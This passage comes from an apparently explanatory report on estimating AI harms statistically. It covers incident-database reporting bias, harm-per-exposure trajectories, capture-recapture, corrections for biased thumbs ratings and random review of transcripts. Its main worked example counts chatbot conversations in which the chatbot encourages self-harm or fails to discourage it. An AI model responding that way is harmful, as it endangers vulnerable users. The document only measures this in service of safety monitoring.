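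Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried adjusting for exposure, media attention and reporting delay. The self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database took an average of 170 days to be reported, so counts for the most recent months tend to be too low. The raw count of these incidents was flat from late 2020 to late 2024. The rate per mile fell, but the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance.

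Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven, so Abraham and colleagues estimated their use from the number of stars that programmers had given eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. The adjusted incident series jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. That date depends on how well stars track deepfake use, and they don't capture scammers' use of commercial apps.

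These adjustments can't help much if the number of reports doesn't rise and fall with the amount of harm. The database's monthly count of self-driving incidents had a correlation of only 0.12 with the collisions companies must report to California. Ortiz, Myers and colleagues (2005) similarly concluded that newspapers' selection biases vary across outlets, times and places.

### A procedure for comparing two years

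Mengesha and colleagues offer the most developed version of the trend view. Their procedure starts with a monitoring question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the event to count and the timeframe. This stops an analyst from quietly changing the definition from one year to the next.

The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for each period, using the best available tier of evidence. Tier 1 is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports. At tier 2, the analyst combines several partial sources. At tier 3, experts suggest a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains. The analyst is only as confident in the result as in the weaker of the two estimates.

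Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate for each period. The directions of the two trends then determine one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Total harm can still grow on a mitigating trajectory, if exposure rises faster than the rate falls.

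This procedure lets researchers leave a question unclassified. Mengesha and colleagues did so for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, after using a yearly dataset from the telecoms company Verizon. Breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50, but breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's records didn't give the size of the firm, the organisations contributing data changed from year to year, and nobody could count the attempted attacks.

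### Chatbots and self-harm

The main example is the number of conversations per year in which an American seeks support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Both 2024 incidents were individual suicides. Of the 12 in 2025, six concerned individuals, three described safety tests and three were general accounts, such as a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The OECD monitor had one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

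Nobody had measured the total directly, so the figure is a tier 2 estimate. It combines ChatGPT's published user numbers with its share of chatbot web traffic and the share of its users who live in the United States. This suggests that weekly American users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. The estimate assumes that 0.15% of these users have a relevant conversation in a given week, which is OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. Multiplying this exposure for each month by the share of responses that OpenAI would consider undesired gives the number of harmful conversations.

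| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.67 |
| Estimated relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Harmful conversations increased by 1.6 million, but exposure grew faster, so harm per exposure fell to about 56% of its earlier level, which is a mitigating trajectory.

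Mengesha and colleagues judged that each harm estimate might be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then ran a simulation that drew values from these ranges. It produced weights of 58.6% for mitigating, 9.8% for escalating and 31.6% for unclassifiable.

Under their formula, harm per exposure falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14% and barely changes in the rest. They subtract the 14% from the 82% and divide the remaining 68% between the trajectories in proportion to how often each occurred. They count everything else as unclassifiable. Because of this deliberately cautious adjustment, 58.6% is not the share of simulations in which chatbots became safer.

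### Where the improvement comes from

The incident reports contributed almost nothing to this result. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the undesired share, so dividing harm by exposure gives back the undesired share. They put that share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December. The 33% for 2025 is the average of these figures weighted by use, so the exposure estimate affects it only by giving more weight to the busier months at the end of the year.

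The simulation doesn't reflect this connection, because it draws harm and exposure independently. If the user numbers were 50% too high in both years, harm and exposure would both be 50% too high and the rate wouldn't change, so the important uncertainty is in the undesired shares.

The error rates behind the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million harmful conversations come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI tested its models on conversations chosen because they were likely to produce a bad response, and it warned that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The estimates are therefore probably too high. The rates also cover only ChatGPT, whose share of chatbot traffic was shrinking, and OpenAI had published none for models before GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024.

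If the tests exaggerate equally for every model, the exaggeration cancels out of the trend, as a constant reporting share does. But OpenAI built its new mental health tests around cases its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. A new model can improve on those cases while failing in others that the tests don't cover. If OpenAI chose the self-harm cases in the same way, the tests would overstate the improvement.

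Another of OpenAI's results suggests a smaller reduction. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult self-harm conversations judged that the October 2025 model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, whereas a fall from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%. Applying the clinicians' figure from August onwards would make the 2025 average about 43% instead of 33%, and harm per exposure would still have fallen, to about 0.71 of its 2024 level. OpenAI separately estimated a 65% reduction in undesired self-harm responses as it introduced new safeguards. The fall is more believable than its size, but both depend on one company's assessment of its own product.

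If the estimates of harmful conversations are right, the database, by contrast, had 0.8 matches per million harmful conversations in 2024 and 3 per million in 2025. The reporting share therefore rose about 3.6 times, or 1.8 times counting only individual people. Anyone who assumed a constant share would have concluded that harm rose sixfold. But the number of matches is tiny, and the procedure's rule is not to read a trend from a database if either year has fewer than three.

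Mengesha and colleagues use incident reports only as a floor for total harm, with the simulation able to discard any draw below it. They don't claim that the matches establish the trend. They acknowledge that the floor usually has little effect at current levels of reporting, and argue that it would matter more as reporting improved. This is reasonable, but the floor for 2025 was only about 10,000, which is too far below the estimate of 4 million to exclude anything plausible. That minimum came from the language model's estimates of how many harms each entry described, and nearly all of it came from two of the general accounts. A rising floor isn't evidence of rising harm either, because the true number could rise or fall a lot and still be above it.

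The procedure is more convincing when harm and exposure come from separate sources. American companies had to report certain crashes involving self-driving vehicles, and they reported 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated from industry figures that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Reported crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles. The 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated, but an error in it wouldn't change the crash count.

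### Estimating what nobody recorded

An analyst could try to estimate the reporting share instead of assuming that it is constant. One way to do this is capture-recapture, which ecologists developed to count animals. They catch and tag some fish, release them, and later check what fraction of a second catch has tags. With incidents, two lists replace the two catches.

Let n₁ and n₂ be the number of incidents on each list, m the number on both and N the unknown total. If being on one list makes an incident no more or less likely to be on the other, then the first list should contain the same fraction of the second list as it does of all incidents. So m/n₂ = n₁/N, which gives

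N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose chatbots cause 1,000 serious injuries in a year. A news-based database contains 200 of them, and hospitals independently record 100. About 20 injuries will be on both lists. An analyst who sees only the lists can estimate the total as 200 × 100 / 20 = 1,000, which matches the true number. The analyst can then calculate that the database's reporting share is 20%, and could repeat the exercise a year later to check whether that share had changed.

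The result changes if a second news-based database replaces the hospital records. Newspapers cover 250 of the 1,000 injuries. The first database includes 200 of those and the second includes 100, so about 80 are in both. The formula gives 200 × 100 / 80 = 250, which is the number of injuries that reached the news. The other 750 could not appear in either database.

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics ran into a similar problem when it used two official lists to estimate how many people the police had killed in 2003–2009 and 2011. Its answer was 7,427. But more than half the states had relied entirely on the media to find deaths for one of the lists, and Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, argued that the publicised killings were also more likely to be on the other. Their correction uses an odds ratio, θ, that measures how strongly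 the lists are linked:

number missing from both = θ × (only on list 1 × only on list 2) / on both

There were 1,939 deaths on only the first list, 1,704 on only the second and 1,681 on both. If the lists were independent (θ = 1), about 1,970 deaths would be missing from both. θ can't be estimated from two lists alone, so Lum and Ball used values from studies of killings in five other countries that had at least three lists. With those values, the estimated total was around 10,000 deaths, which corresponds to a θ of about 2.4, and the estimated share missing from both lists rose from 28% to 47%.

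A news-based list can work well alongside a different kind of record. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared the Guardian newspaper's list of people killed by American police in 2015 with death certificates. It found 599 deaths on only the newspaper's list, 36 identified only by the certificates and 487 on both, which implies that another 44 were missing from both, for a total of 1,166. The newspaper had found 93% of the deaths, while the certificates identified 45%. Even these lists aren't fully independent, because journalists and coroners both get information from the police.

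With more lists, analysts can estimate some of the links between them. But Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) showed in *Recapture or Precapture?* that the standard models can still be seriously wrong when one source passes cases directly to another. An AI incident database whose editors look for entries in other databases would have this problem.

Political scientists have tried the method on news data. *No News Is Good News* (Hendrix and Salehyan, 2015) proposed using it to estimate how many events news sources miss. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for AI incidents. The nearest attempt is *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), which used the method to count actions missing from AI agents' logs and found that it could fail badly without any sign in the output.

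Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on many of the same sources, which would make the estimated total too low. Missed matches would make it too high. If the analyst in the hospital example recognised only 10 of the 20 shared cases, the estimate would double to 2,000. Comparing estimates from two years wouldn't necessarily show whether injuries had increased. If newspapers covered 500 of the 1,000 injuries in the second year instead of 250, the estimate from two news-based databases would double while the number of injuries stayed the same.

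## The case for correcting feedback with a statistical model

A company that runs a chatbot has a record of the conversations nobody complained about, which the editors of an incident database lack. If it can work out from this record how likely each kind of conversation was to receive a rating, it can give more weight to ratings from the kinds that seldom receive one, and so turn biased feedback into a fair estimate. Pollsters already depend on this approach to adjust the answers they get. Even polls that start from a random sample often get no answer from more than 90% of the people in it, according to Bailey (2025) in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*.

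Correcting feedback for nonresponse requires a record of the users who stayed silent. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on consumer panels that combine real answers with a language model's predictions, allows a correction only if the firm knows everyone it invited, who responded, and the same background facts about both groups. Nobody has a comparable list of unreported AI harms, so these methods suit user feedback much better than incident reports.

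### Weighting the ratings

The simplest correction is post-stratification, which recovered the true harm rate in the earlier medical example by weighting each topic's rate by its share of use. For any set of groups, the formula is:

estimate = Σ (N_g / N) × ȳ_g

Here N_g is the number of conversations in group g, N is the total, and ȳ_g is the share of the group's ratings that are complaints. Ratings must be missing at random within each group, and every group must have some ratings, because a group nobody rates has no ȳ_g.

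Inverse-probability weighting applies the same idea to individual ratings. If users rate one in 20 conversations of a certain kind, each of those ratings stands for 20 conversations. With p_i as the response propensity of conversation i, the estimate is a sum over the rated conversations:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ Y_i / p_i

In the medical example, users rated 5% of medical conversations and 1% of the others. Each of the 40 medical complaints therefore counts as 20, and each of the two other complaints counts as 100. That makes 800 + 200 = 1,000 harmful conversations out of 10,000, which matches the true rate of 10%.

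Survey statisticians first used this formula for random samples, where they set the probabilities themselves. With nonresponse they have to estimate p_i, often with a logistic regression on known characteristics. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, set out two conditions for this to work. Responses must be missing at random, and nobody's propensity can be zero or close to it, a condition called positivity. They call positivity an idealisation, because most surveys include a few "hardcore nonrespondents" who will effectively never answer.

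Very small propensities also make the estimate unstable. If users rate one in 2,000 conversations on some topic, a single complaint on that topic adds 2,000 harmful conversations to the estimate, or 20 percentage points in the running example. Statistical agencies limit this problem by grouping people with similar estimated propensities and using each group's actual response rate.

An analyst can also add a second model, m(x), that predicts harm from a conversation's known characteristics x:

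estimate = (1/N) × [Σ m(x_i) over all conversations + Σ (Y_i − m(x_i)) / p_i over rated ones]

This method predicts a rating for every conversation, then corrects the predictions using the weighted errors among rated conversations. Statisticians call the estimate doubly robust because it approaches the right answer as data accumulate if either the model predicting ratings or the model predicting who responds is correct. In this form, it still relies on ratings being missing at random, and it was biased in Bailey's simulations when the outcome affected who responded.

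### When harm prompts the rating

Suppose instead that, in the same 10,000 conversations, harm makes users of every kind five times as likely to leave a rating. They rate 25% of harmful medical conversations and 5% of harmless ones. For other topics the figures are 5% and 1%.

| | Conversations | Harmful | Complaints | Thumbs-up | Response rate | Harm rate among ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
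| Medical | 2,000 | 800 | 200 | 60 | 13% | 76.9% |
| Other | 8,000 | 200 | 10 | 78 | 1.1% | 11.4% |

The plain average of the ratings gives a harm rate of 60%. Post-stratification gives 0.2 × 76.9% + 0.8 × 11.4%, or 24.5%, and inverse-probability weighting with the response rates in the table gives the same figure. Both methods remove most of the error, but their estimate is still more than double the true 10%. Splitting the topics more finely won't help if the factor of five also applies within each subtopic.

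An analyst who knew that factor could complete the correction. Dividing the odds of harm among ratings by five gives harm rates of 40% for medical conversations and 2.5% for the others, for a weighted average of 10%. The more ambitious methods are attempts to learn the factor or replace it with an informed guess.

Many statisticians would first try to record more about each conversation, to explain more of the difference. In a discussion under the blog post *Survey Statistics* (2025), Andrew Gelman quoted a paper he had co-written on adjusting polls for party or past vote. The census doesn't record either, so pollsters have to estimate the population totals, but the paper argued that "imperfectly adjusting could be better than not even trying". A chatbot company might record whether the user rephrased the same question several times, a sign of dissatisfaction that it can see in both rated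 and unrated conversations.

### Borrowing strength across small groups

Adding characteristics multiplies the groups, and soon most of them have only a handful of ratings. Multilevel regression with post-stratification deals with this by letting the groups share information. The analyst fits one model to all of them, then averages the fitted rates by true share of use:

harm rate in group g = logit⁻¹(βx_g + a_g), with a_g ~ Normal(0, σ²)

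estimate = Σ (N_g / N) × fitted rate in group g

The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability. The term βx_g is what the group's known characteristics predict, and a_g is how far the group departs from that prediction. If groups differ little, σ is small and the model pulls its estimates for groups with few ratings towards the prediction.

Suppose the average harm rate is 10% and a simpler version of the model gives this average the weight of 20 ratings. A topic with two ratings, both complaints, then gets an estimated rate of (2 + 2) / (2 + 20), or 18%, instead of 100%. A topic with 200 ratings, all complaints, gets 92%.

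The method has worked well in polling when the analyst had data on the right characteristics of respondents. *Survey Statistics* describes a study of an apparent swing in voter support after a presidential debate. Adjusting for party as well as demographics removed most of the swing, which had come largely from changes in who was answering. But pooling addresses sparse data, and Bailey lists it among the methods that assume responses are missing at random. If dissatisfied users respond more often in every group, pooling preserves that shared bias.

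### Modelling the decision to respond

In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a selection model that allows response to depend on the outcome. It has two equations, one for the outcome Y and one for a person's willingness to respond, W:

Y = αx + ε

W = βz + η, and the person responds if W > 0

The errors ε and η stand for everything the analyst hasn't recorded. Heckman's model assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ (here a correlation, not a response propensity). If ρ is zero, responses are missing at random. Otherwise the average among respondents shifts:

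average Y among respondents = αx + ρσ × φ(βz) / Φ(βz)

Here σ is the standard deviation of ε, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The fraction is about 2.4 for someone with a 2% chance of responding and 0.05 for someone with a 98% chance. Analysts can therefore estimate ρ by comparing respondents who were unlikely to respond with those who were nearly certain to. This formula suits numerical outcomes such as severity scores, and there are related versions for yes-or-no outcomes.

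The comparison is most credible when z includes a variable that affects response but not the outcome. In HIV surveys, for example, people who know or suspect that they have the virus are less likely to agree to a test, so imputing their results from recorded characteristics gives biased answers. McGovern, Bärnighausen and colleagues (2015), in *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates*, used the interviewer's identity, which is typically associated with whether people take the test but is unlikely to be related to whether they have HIV. The corrections can be substantial. Clark and Houle (2014), in *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models*, set out to check an earlier study in which such a model had greatly changed the HIV prevalence estimate for Zambian men.

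Without such a variable, the correction depends heavily on the assumed shape of the errors. In *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris (2026) used respondents' ratings of the interview as a sign of how reluctant they had been, then extrapolated from the most reluctant respondents to people who never answered. They applied this method to about 3,000 people in the 2024 American National Election Study, assuming 65% nonresponse. The correction raised the estimated share of people who were only slightly satisfied with life or not satisfied at all from 11% to 31%, but barely changed the estimates of opinion on the death penalty.

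The life satisfaction result depends on whether people who dislike an interview are closer to refusing it. Unhappy people may just rate everything lower, including interviews. Lafférs and colleagues present the result to illustrate sensitivity and accept that it depends on the assumed structure.

Bailey prefers to create the needed variable with an experiment. In March 2019 the polling company Ipsos drew 3,573 people from its panel. It asked half of them, chosen at random, political questions in the ordinary way, and let the other half choose between politics, sports, films and health. Of those asked directly, 61% answered a question about voting, compared with 22% of those offered a choice. Because the assignment was random, both halves should contain the same share of likely voters, so any difference between their answers is evidence about how the wish to vote affects the wish to respond.

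Ordinary weighting put the share of people "absolutely certain" to vote at 75%, while Bailey's model put it at about 57%, closer to typical turnout in midterm elections. The model also raised the estimate of President Trump's approval among white Midwesterners from 43% to 58%, though it hardly changed the estimate for the whole sample. There is no census of white Midwesterners' opinions to check the 58% against.

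The method requires the experiment to shift the odds of responding equally for people with different outcomes. Bailey concedes that the estimate could be worse than ordinary weighting if the offer of other topics put off Trump's supporters more than his critics. *Survey Statistics* describes a warning from Sharon Lohr, who drew three models of response that all fit the same data perfectly. Ordinary weighting is right under one, Bailey's method is right under another, and it isn't clear what an analyst should do under the third.

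A chatbot company could run a similar experiment by showing a more prominent rating request to randomly chosen users, but thumbs ratings are so rare that it might learn little. In the original example of 10,000 conversations, users rate 5% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones, and complaints make up 35.7% of ratings. If the new request doubled everyone's odds of responding, complaints would fall only to 34.8% of ratings, because doubling small odds nearly doubles the number of ratings for both harmful and harmless conversations. The company would need more than 20,000 ratings with each version of the request to distinguish that change from chance. If the request multiplied the odds by ten, the share would fall to 29.5%, a change the company could detect with a few hundred ratings per version.

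### Two counts and three unknowns

Roderick Little, another statistician whose comments appear in *Survey Statistics*, suggested using a prior for whatever the analyst can't determine from the data. A prior is a distribution describing which values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco apply this idea to chatbot ratings, adapting earlier work on recommender systems.

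Their procedure begins with a model that turns each user's prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering algorithm then groups the prompts into topics. For each topic the company knows the number of conversations, thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. It wants q, the share of conversations that were good, but the counts also depend on r₊, the share of good conversations that users rate, and r₋, the share of bad ones:

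thumbs-ups / conversations = q × r₊

thumbs-downs / conversations = (1 − q) × r₋

These are two equations with three unknowns, so infinitely many combinations fit. Statisticians describe q as unidentifiable. The 90 thumbs-ups and 50 thumbs-downs from the running example could come from any of these situations:

| Good conversations (q) | Good ones rated (r₊) | Bad ones rated (r₋) | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
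|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95% | 10% | 90 | 50 |
| 90% | 1% | 5% | 90 | 50 |
| 64% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 90 | 50 |
| 50% | 1.8% | 1% | 90 | 50 |

Morandi and Viswanathan address this problem by setting priors on how users respond. They centre r₊ on 7%, with about two-thirds of the probability between 4% and 12%, and they centre the ratio r₋/r₊ on 2.5, with about two-thirds between 1.4 and 4.6. They leave the prior on quality uninformative, arguing that an informative one would assume the answer. Finally, they combine the topic estimates, weighting each by its topic's share of use.

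### The UltraFeedback simulation

Testing such a model requires data that include the true quality of every answer. Morandi and Viswanathan used UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 prompts with four model answers each, scored by the language model GPT-4. They drew 5,000 prompts with 20,000 answers and counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as good, so 62.5% of the answers were good. They then hid the scores and simulated user ratings. In each topic, satisfied users rated between 2% and 12% of answers, and dissatisfied users responded one to ten times as often.

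| Method | Estimated quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of ratings | 26.2% | – |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 37.9% | – |
| Satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally within a topic | 36.4% | 33.1–39.5% |
| Same two response rates in every topic | 84.7% | 83.2–86.0% |
| Separate response rates by topic, weak priors | 30.0% | 14.0–52.7% |
| One quality level and two response rates overall | 37.1% | 18.7–58.6% |
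| Separate response rates by topic, informative priors | 54.8% | 37.6–72.0% |

Only the informative model's interval contained the true quality. Morandi and Viswanathan then kept the answers fixed and simulated 50 new sets of response behaviour and ratings. The informative model's interval contained the true quality all 50 times, but it was typically 40 percentage points wide, and the model's estimate was too low in 45 of the runs. The model that assumes equal response rates within topics had intervals only about 6 points wide, and none of the 50 contained the true quality.

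They also varied the largest possible ratio between the response rates of dissatisfied and satisfied users. The errors below are in percentage points:

| Largest ratio | Plain average | Inverse-probability weighting | Informative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

When dissatisfaction has no effect on response, the informative model is the worst of the three because its prior leads it to adjust for a bias that isn't there, though its interval still contained the true value. If dissatisfied users respond more often, it is far more accurate than the other two.

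### How much of the answer comes from the priors

The simulation favoured the informative model. Satisfied users' response rates ranged from 2% to 12% and averaged 7%, exactly where the prior was centred. About 4.4% of all conversations received a thumbs-up, and dividing 4.4% by 7% gives a quality of 62%, almost exactly the true value, without any clustering or Bayesian computation.

The other prior lowered the estimate. There were about 2.8 thumbs-downs for each thumbs-up, which implies a quality of 47% if the response ratio is 2.5. The model's 55% lies between the two figures. These pooled calculations ignore differences between topics, but they show how directly the result depends on the priors. With r₊ centred on 5%, the same division would give 87%, and with 10% it would give 44%. Morandi and Viswanathan's prior treats both values of r₊ as plausible. The full model's estimate would change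 less, since it also uses the ratio.

The 50 runs don't test this weakness. Each drew response rates from the same ranges, so the average response rate among satisfied users stayed near 7%, and true quality was 62.5% every time. A more demanding test would vary the true quality and centre the prior on the wrong value.

Morandi and Viswanathan say that a company can set the priors from its dashboard without labelling any conversations. But the dashboard shows thumbs-ups as a share of all conversations, which is q × r₊, and getting r₊ from that requires a value for q. They assume that q is about 50%, and putting the resulting priors back into the two equations returns the same 50%. In the running example, this assumption centres r₊ on 1.8% and the ratio on 0.56, as in the last row of the table of possible situations. Harm would then seem to affect half of all conversations, when the true figure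 is 10% and the true ratio is five.

They argue that this is not circular because wide priors can absorb the error for any quality between 30% and 70%, a range they consider wider than is reasonable for a commercial product. Yet the deployed system they use to motivate the work had an estimated quality of 83%. Even within their range, if thumbs-downs are twice as common as thumbs-ups, the true response ratio could be anywhere from 0.9 to 4.7. That is wider than the range of 1.1 to 3.6 that holds two-thirds of the probability in a prior centred on 2.

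More persuasively, they recommend calibrating the priors once, on a past period, and keeping them fixed as the chatbot changes. A later rise in quality would then raise the estimate, as long as users' response habits stayed the same. This would help a company track improvement even if the initial estimate was wrong.

The clustering algorithm also discarded 9,768 of the 20,000 answers because their prompts didn't fit any topic. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that forcing unusual prompts into topics would weaken the estimates, and report that changing the minimum topic size didn't change how the methods ranked in accuracy. But a company measuring harm may most need to include the unusual conversations. Every rating in the simulation was also truthful, while real ratings contain measurement error.

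The evidence from a real product is weaker. In *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, Gupta and Morandi (2025) claim that feedback showed 34% quality when the corrected figure was 83%. They published the paper themselves on Technical Disclosure Commons, a free website where companies and individuals post inventions, often to stop others from patenting them (Technical Disclosure Commons, *Frequently Asked Questions*). The gap shows that a correction can change the result a great deal, but it would be evidence of accuracy only if someone had measured the product's quality independently.

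Morandi and Viswanathan recommend that a company have people judge a small set of conversations and compare the average with the model's estimate. They also advise varying the priors within plausible limits and treating a large change in the estimate as a sign that the data contain too little information. A model's fit to the ratings is a poor substitute for these checks. The informative model and the one with equal response rates scored almost the same on a standard measure of predictive fit, though their errors were 8 and 26 points, respectively.

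If the company chooses the labelled conversations at random, about 30 would give an interval as narrow as the informative model's. With 200, the interval would be about 13 points wide instead of 34. The model may therefore be most useful when combined with a labelled sample. The sample gives q, and the two equations then give r₊ and r₋. The company can use those measured rates to interpret its ratings until it next checks the rates.

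### Stating a range instead

Analysts who distrust every model of response can still calculate what the ratings rule out. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds that make no assumption about nonrespondents. The lower bound treats every unrated conversation as harmless, and the upper bound treats every one as harmful:

complaints / N ≤ true harm rate ≤ (complaints + unrated conversations) / N

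With 50 complaints, 90 thumbs-ups and 9,860 unrated conversations, the harm rate lies between 0.5% and 99.1%. The width of this range equals the nonresponse rate, so a company whose users rate 1.4% of conversations always gets a range 98.6 points wide, no matter how many conversations it has.

A stated limit on the response ratio narrows the range. The odds of harm among the ratings are 50 to 90, and dividing them by the ratio gives the true odds:

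| Users rate harmful conversations, compared with harmless ones | True harm rate |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.5–99.1% |
| Between a tenth as often and 10 times as often | 5.3–84.7% |
| Between equally often and 10 times as often | 5.3–35.7% |
| Between 3 and 7 times as often | 7.4–15.6% |

Assuming that harmed users respond at least as often as other users removes most of the upper range. That assumption may be reasonable for answers that annoy users, but not for harms they fail to notice. Readers who doubt the 3-to-7 limit can use the table to see what a different limit would imply. The ranges leave out chance variation in the ratings, which would widen them slightly.

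The limit can also apply to the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) gives an example with six people, three of whom have known values between 0 and 1, averaging 0.1. With no assumptions, the average for all six lies between 0.05 and 0.55. If the analyst assumes that the other three average within 0.2 of the known ones, the range shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.2. The true average is 0.417, which falls outside the narrower range. An analyst can calculate how likely a gap of any given size is when the sample is random, but has to rely on a judgement about behaviour to set the limit for voluntary ratings.

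Other information can narrow the range of estimates without specifying the response ratio. Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, use known response rates and population averages to rule out patterns of selection that don't match them. They obtained informative ranges for the effect of education on income in UK Biobank, a health study whose volunteers differ greatly from the general population. A chatbot company could similarly require any weighting of its ratings to reproduce the true mix of topics. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities* (2017) narrows the range by assuming that the distribution of outcomes has a certain shape. The range shrinks a lot if that shape is a normal curve, and less under weaker assumptions. This might help with severity scores, but not with a yes-or-no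 measure of harm, which has no such shape.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes applying Manski's bounds to incident databases to estimate how much selective reporting could explain an apparent link between automation and harm. The paper leaves the calculation to future work, and the ranges would probably be very wide. Suppose that 6% of incidents reach a database, about the median reporting rate for drug reactions, and that 70% of those involve highly automated systems. Such systems could then account for anywhere from 4% to 98% of all incidents. The proposal also requires knowing the fraction of incidents that went unreported.

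Srivastava and Sah would add an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain a link completely. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the E-value is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)). If highly automated systems appeared to cause harm three times as often as others, the hidden cause would have to be associated with both automation and harm by a factor of at least 5.4. This helps check whether the link could arise because, for example, riskier companies automate more. It doesn't address the possibility that journalists are more interested in failures of automated systems, which could produce the same ratio with no difference in harm.

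## The case for sampling conversations at random

A company that keeps its chatbot's transcripts can read some of the unrated conversations instead of guessing what they contain. Supporters of random sampling would spend little effort on correcting volunteered ratings, and would instead draw conversations at random and have someone judge each one, whether or not the user had rated it. A user's willingness to complain then doesn't affect which conversations end up in the data.

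### Following up people who didn't answer

In 1946 two statisticians at the US Census Bureau, Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, worked out a version of this for postal surveys. The survey office mails a questionnaire to everyone in its sample. Many people don't reply, and sending interviewers to all of them would cost too much, so the office picks some of the nonrespondents at random and interviews only those. The postal replies stand for the people who replied, and the interviews stand for everyone who didn't:

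estimate = (N₁ × ȳ₁ + N₂ × ȳ₂) / N

Here N₁ people replied and N₂ didn't, N is the total, ȳ₁ is the average among the replies, and ȳ₂ is the average among the interviewed nonrespondents.

In the running example, users rated 140 of the 10,000 conversations, complained about 50 and left 9,860 unrated. Suppose the company draws 400 of the unrated conversations at random and reviewers judge 38 of them harmful, or 9.5%. The estimate is then (50 + 9,860 × 0.095) / 10,000, or 9.9%. Its standard error is 0.986 × √(0.095 × 0.905 / 400), or about 1.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 7% to 13%, which includes the true rate of 10%. The estimate from ratings alone was 36%, and the bounds calculated without assumptions about unrated conversations ran from 0.5% to 99.1%.

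Almost all of that accuracy comes from the 400 reviews. If the company ignored its ratings and reviewed 400 conversations drawn from the full 10,000, the margin of error would grow only from 2.8 points to 2.9. The total number of conversations hardly matters either. With ten million conversations and the same harm rate, 400 reviews would still give a margin of about 3 points.

Every conversation needs a known chance of selection, but the chances don't have to be equal. In the earlier medical example, 40% of medical conversations were harmful, compared with 2.5% of the others. A company could review 200 conversations from each group and weight each group's rate of harm by its share of use, which would cut the margin of error to 2.1 points for the same amount of work. This is inverse-probability weighting with probabilities the company already knows.

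*Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* (Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel) reports that statistical agencies have followed up random subsamples of nonrespondents since Hansen and Hurwitz's work. The Census Bureau used the method in its American Community Survey, according to NORC, an American survey research organisation. The Bureau first mailed questionnaires, then telephoned, and then selected a subsample of the households that still hadn't responded. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes a trial in two rounds of the Canadian Social Survey, in which statisticians limited telephone follow-up to a random subsample.

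People in the subsample can still refuse, though, which leaves the survey office with the same nonresponse problem. Thompson and colleagues cite statisticians who doubt that a random sample with high nonresponse should still be called random. A company reviewing transcripts doesn't have this problem, as long as it is allowed to read any conversation it draws.

### Asking for a rating at random moments

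A company that wants the user's own opinion could have its chatbot ask for a rating in randomly chosen conversations. Suppose it asks in 2,000 of the 10,000 conversations, of which about 200 will be harmful. Users still decide whether to answer. If 30% answer after a harmful conversation and 15% after a harmless one, the company gets 60 thumbs-downs and 270 thumbs-ups, and the harm rate appears to be 18%. That is better than 36%, but only because the example assumes that a direct request narrows the gap in response rates from fivefold to twofold.

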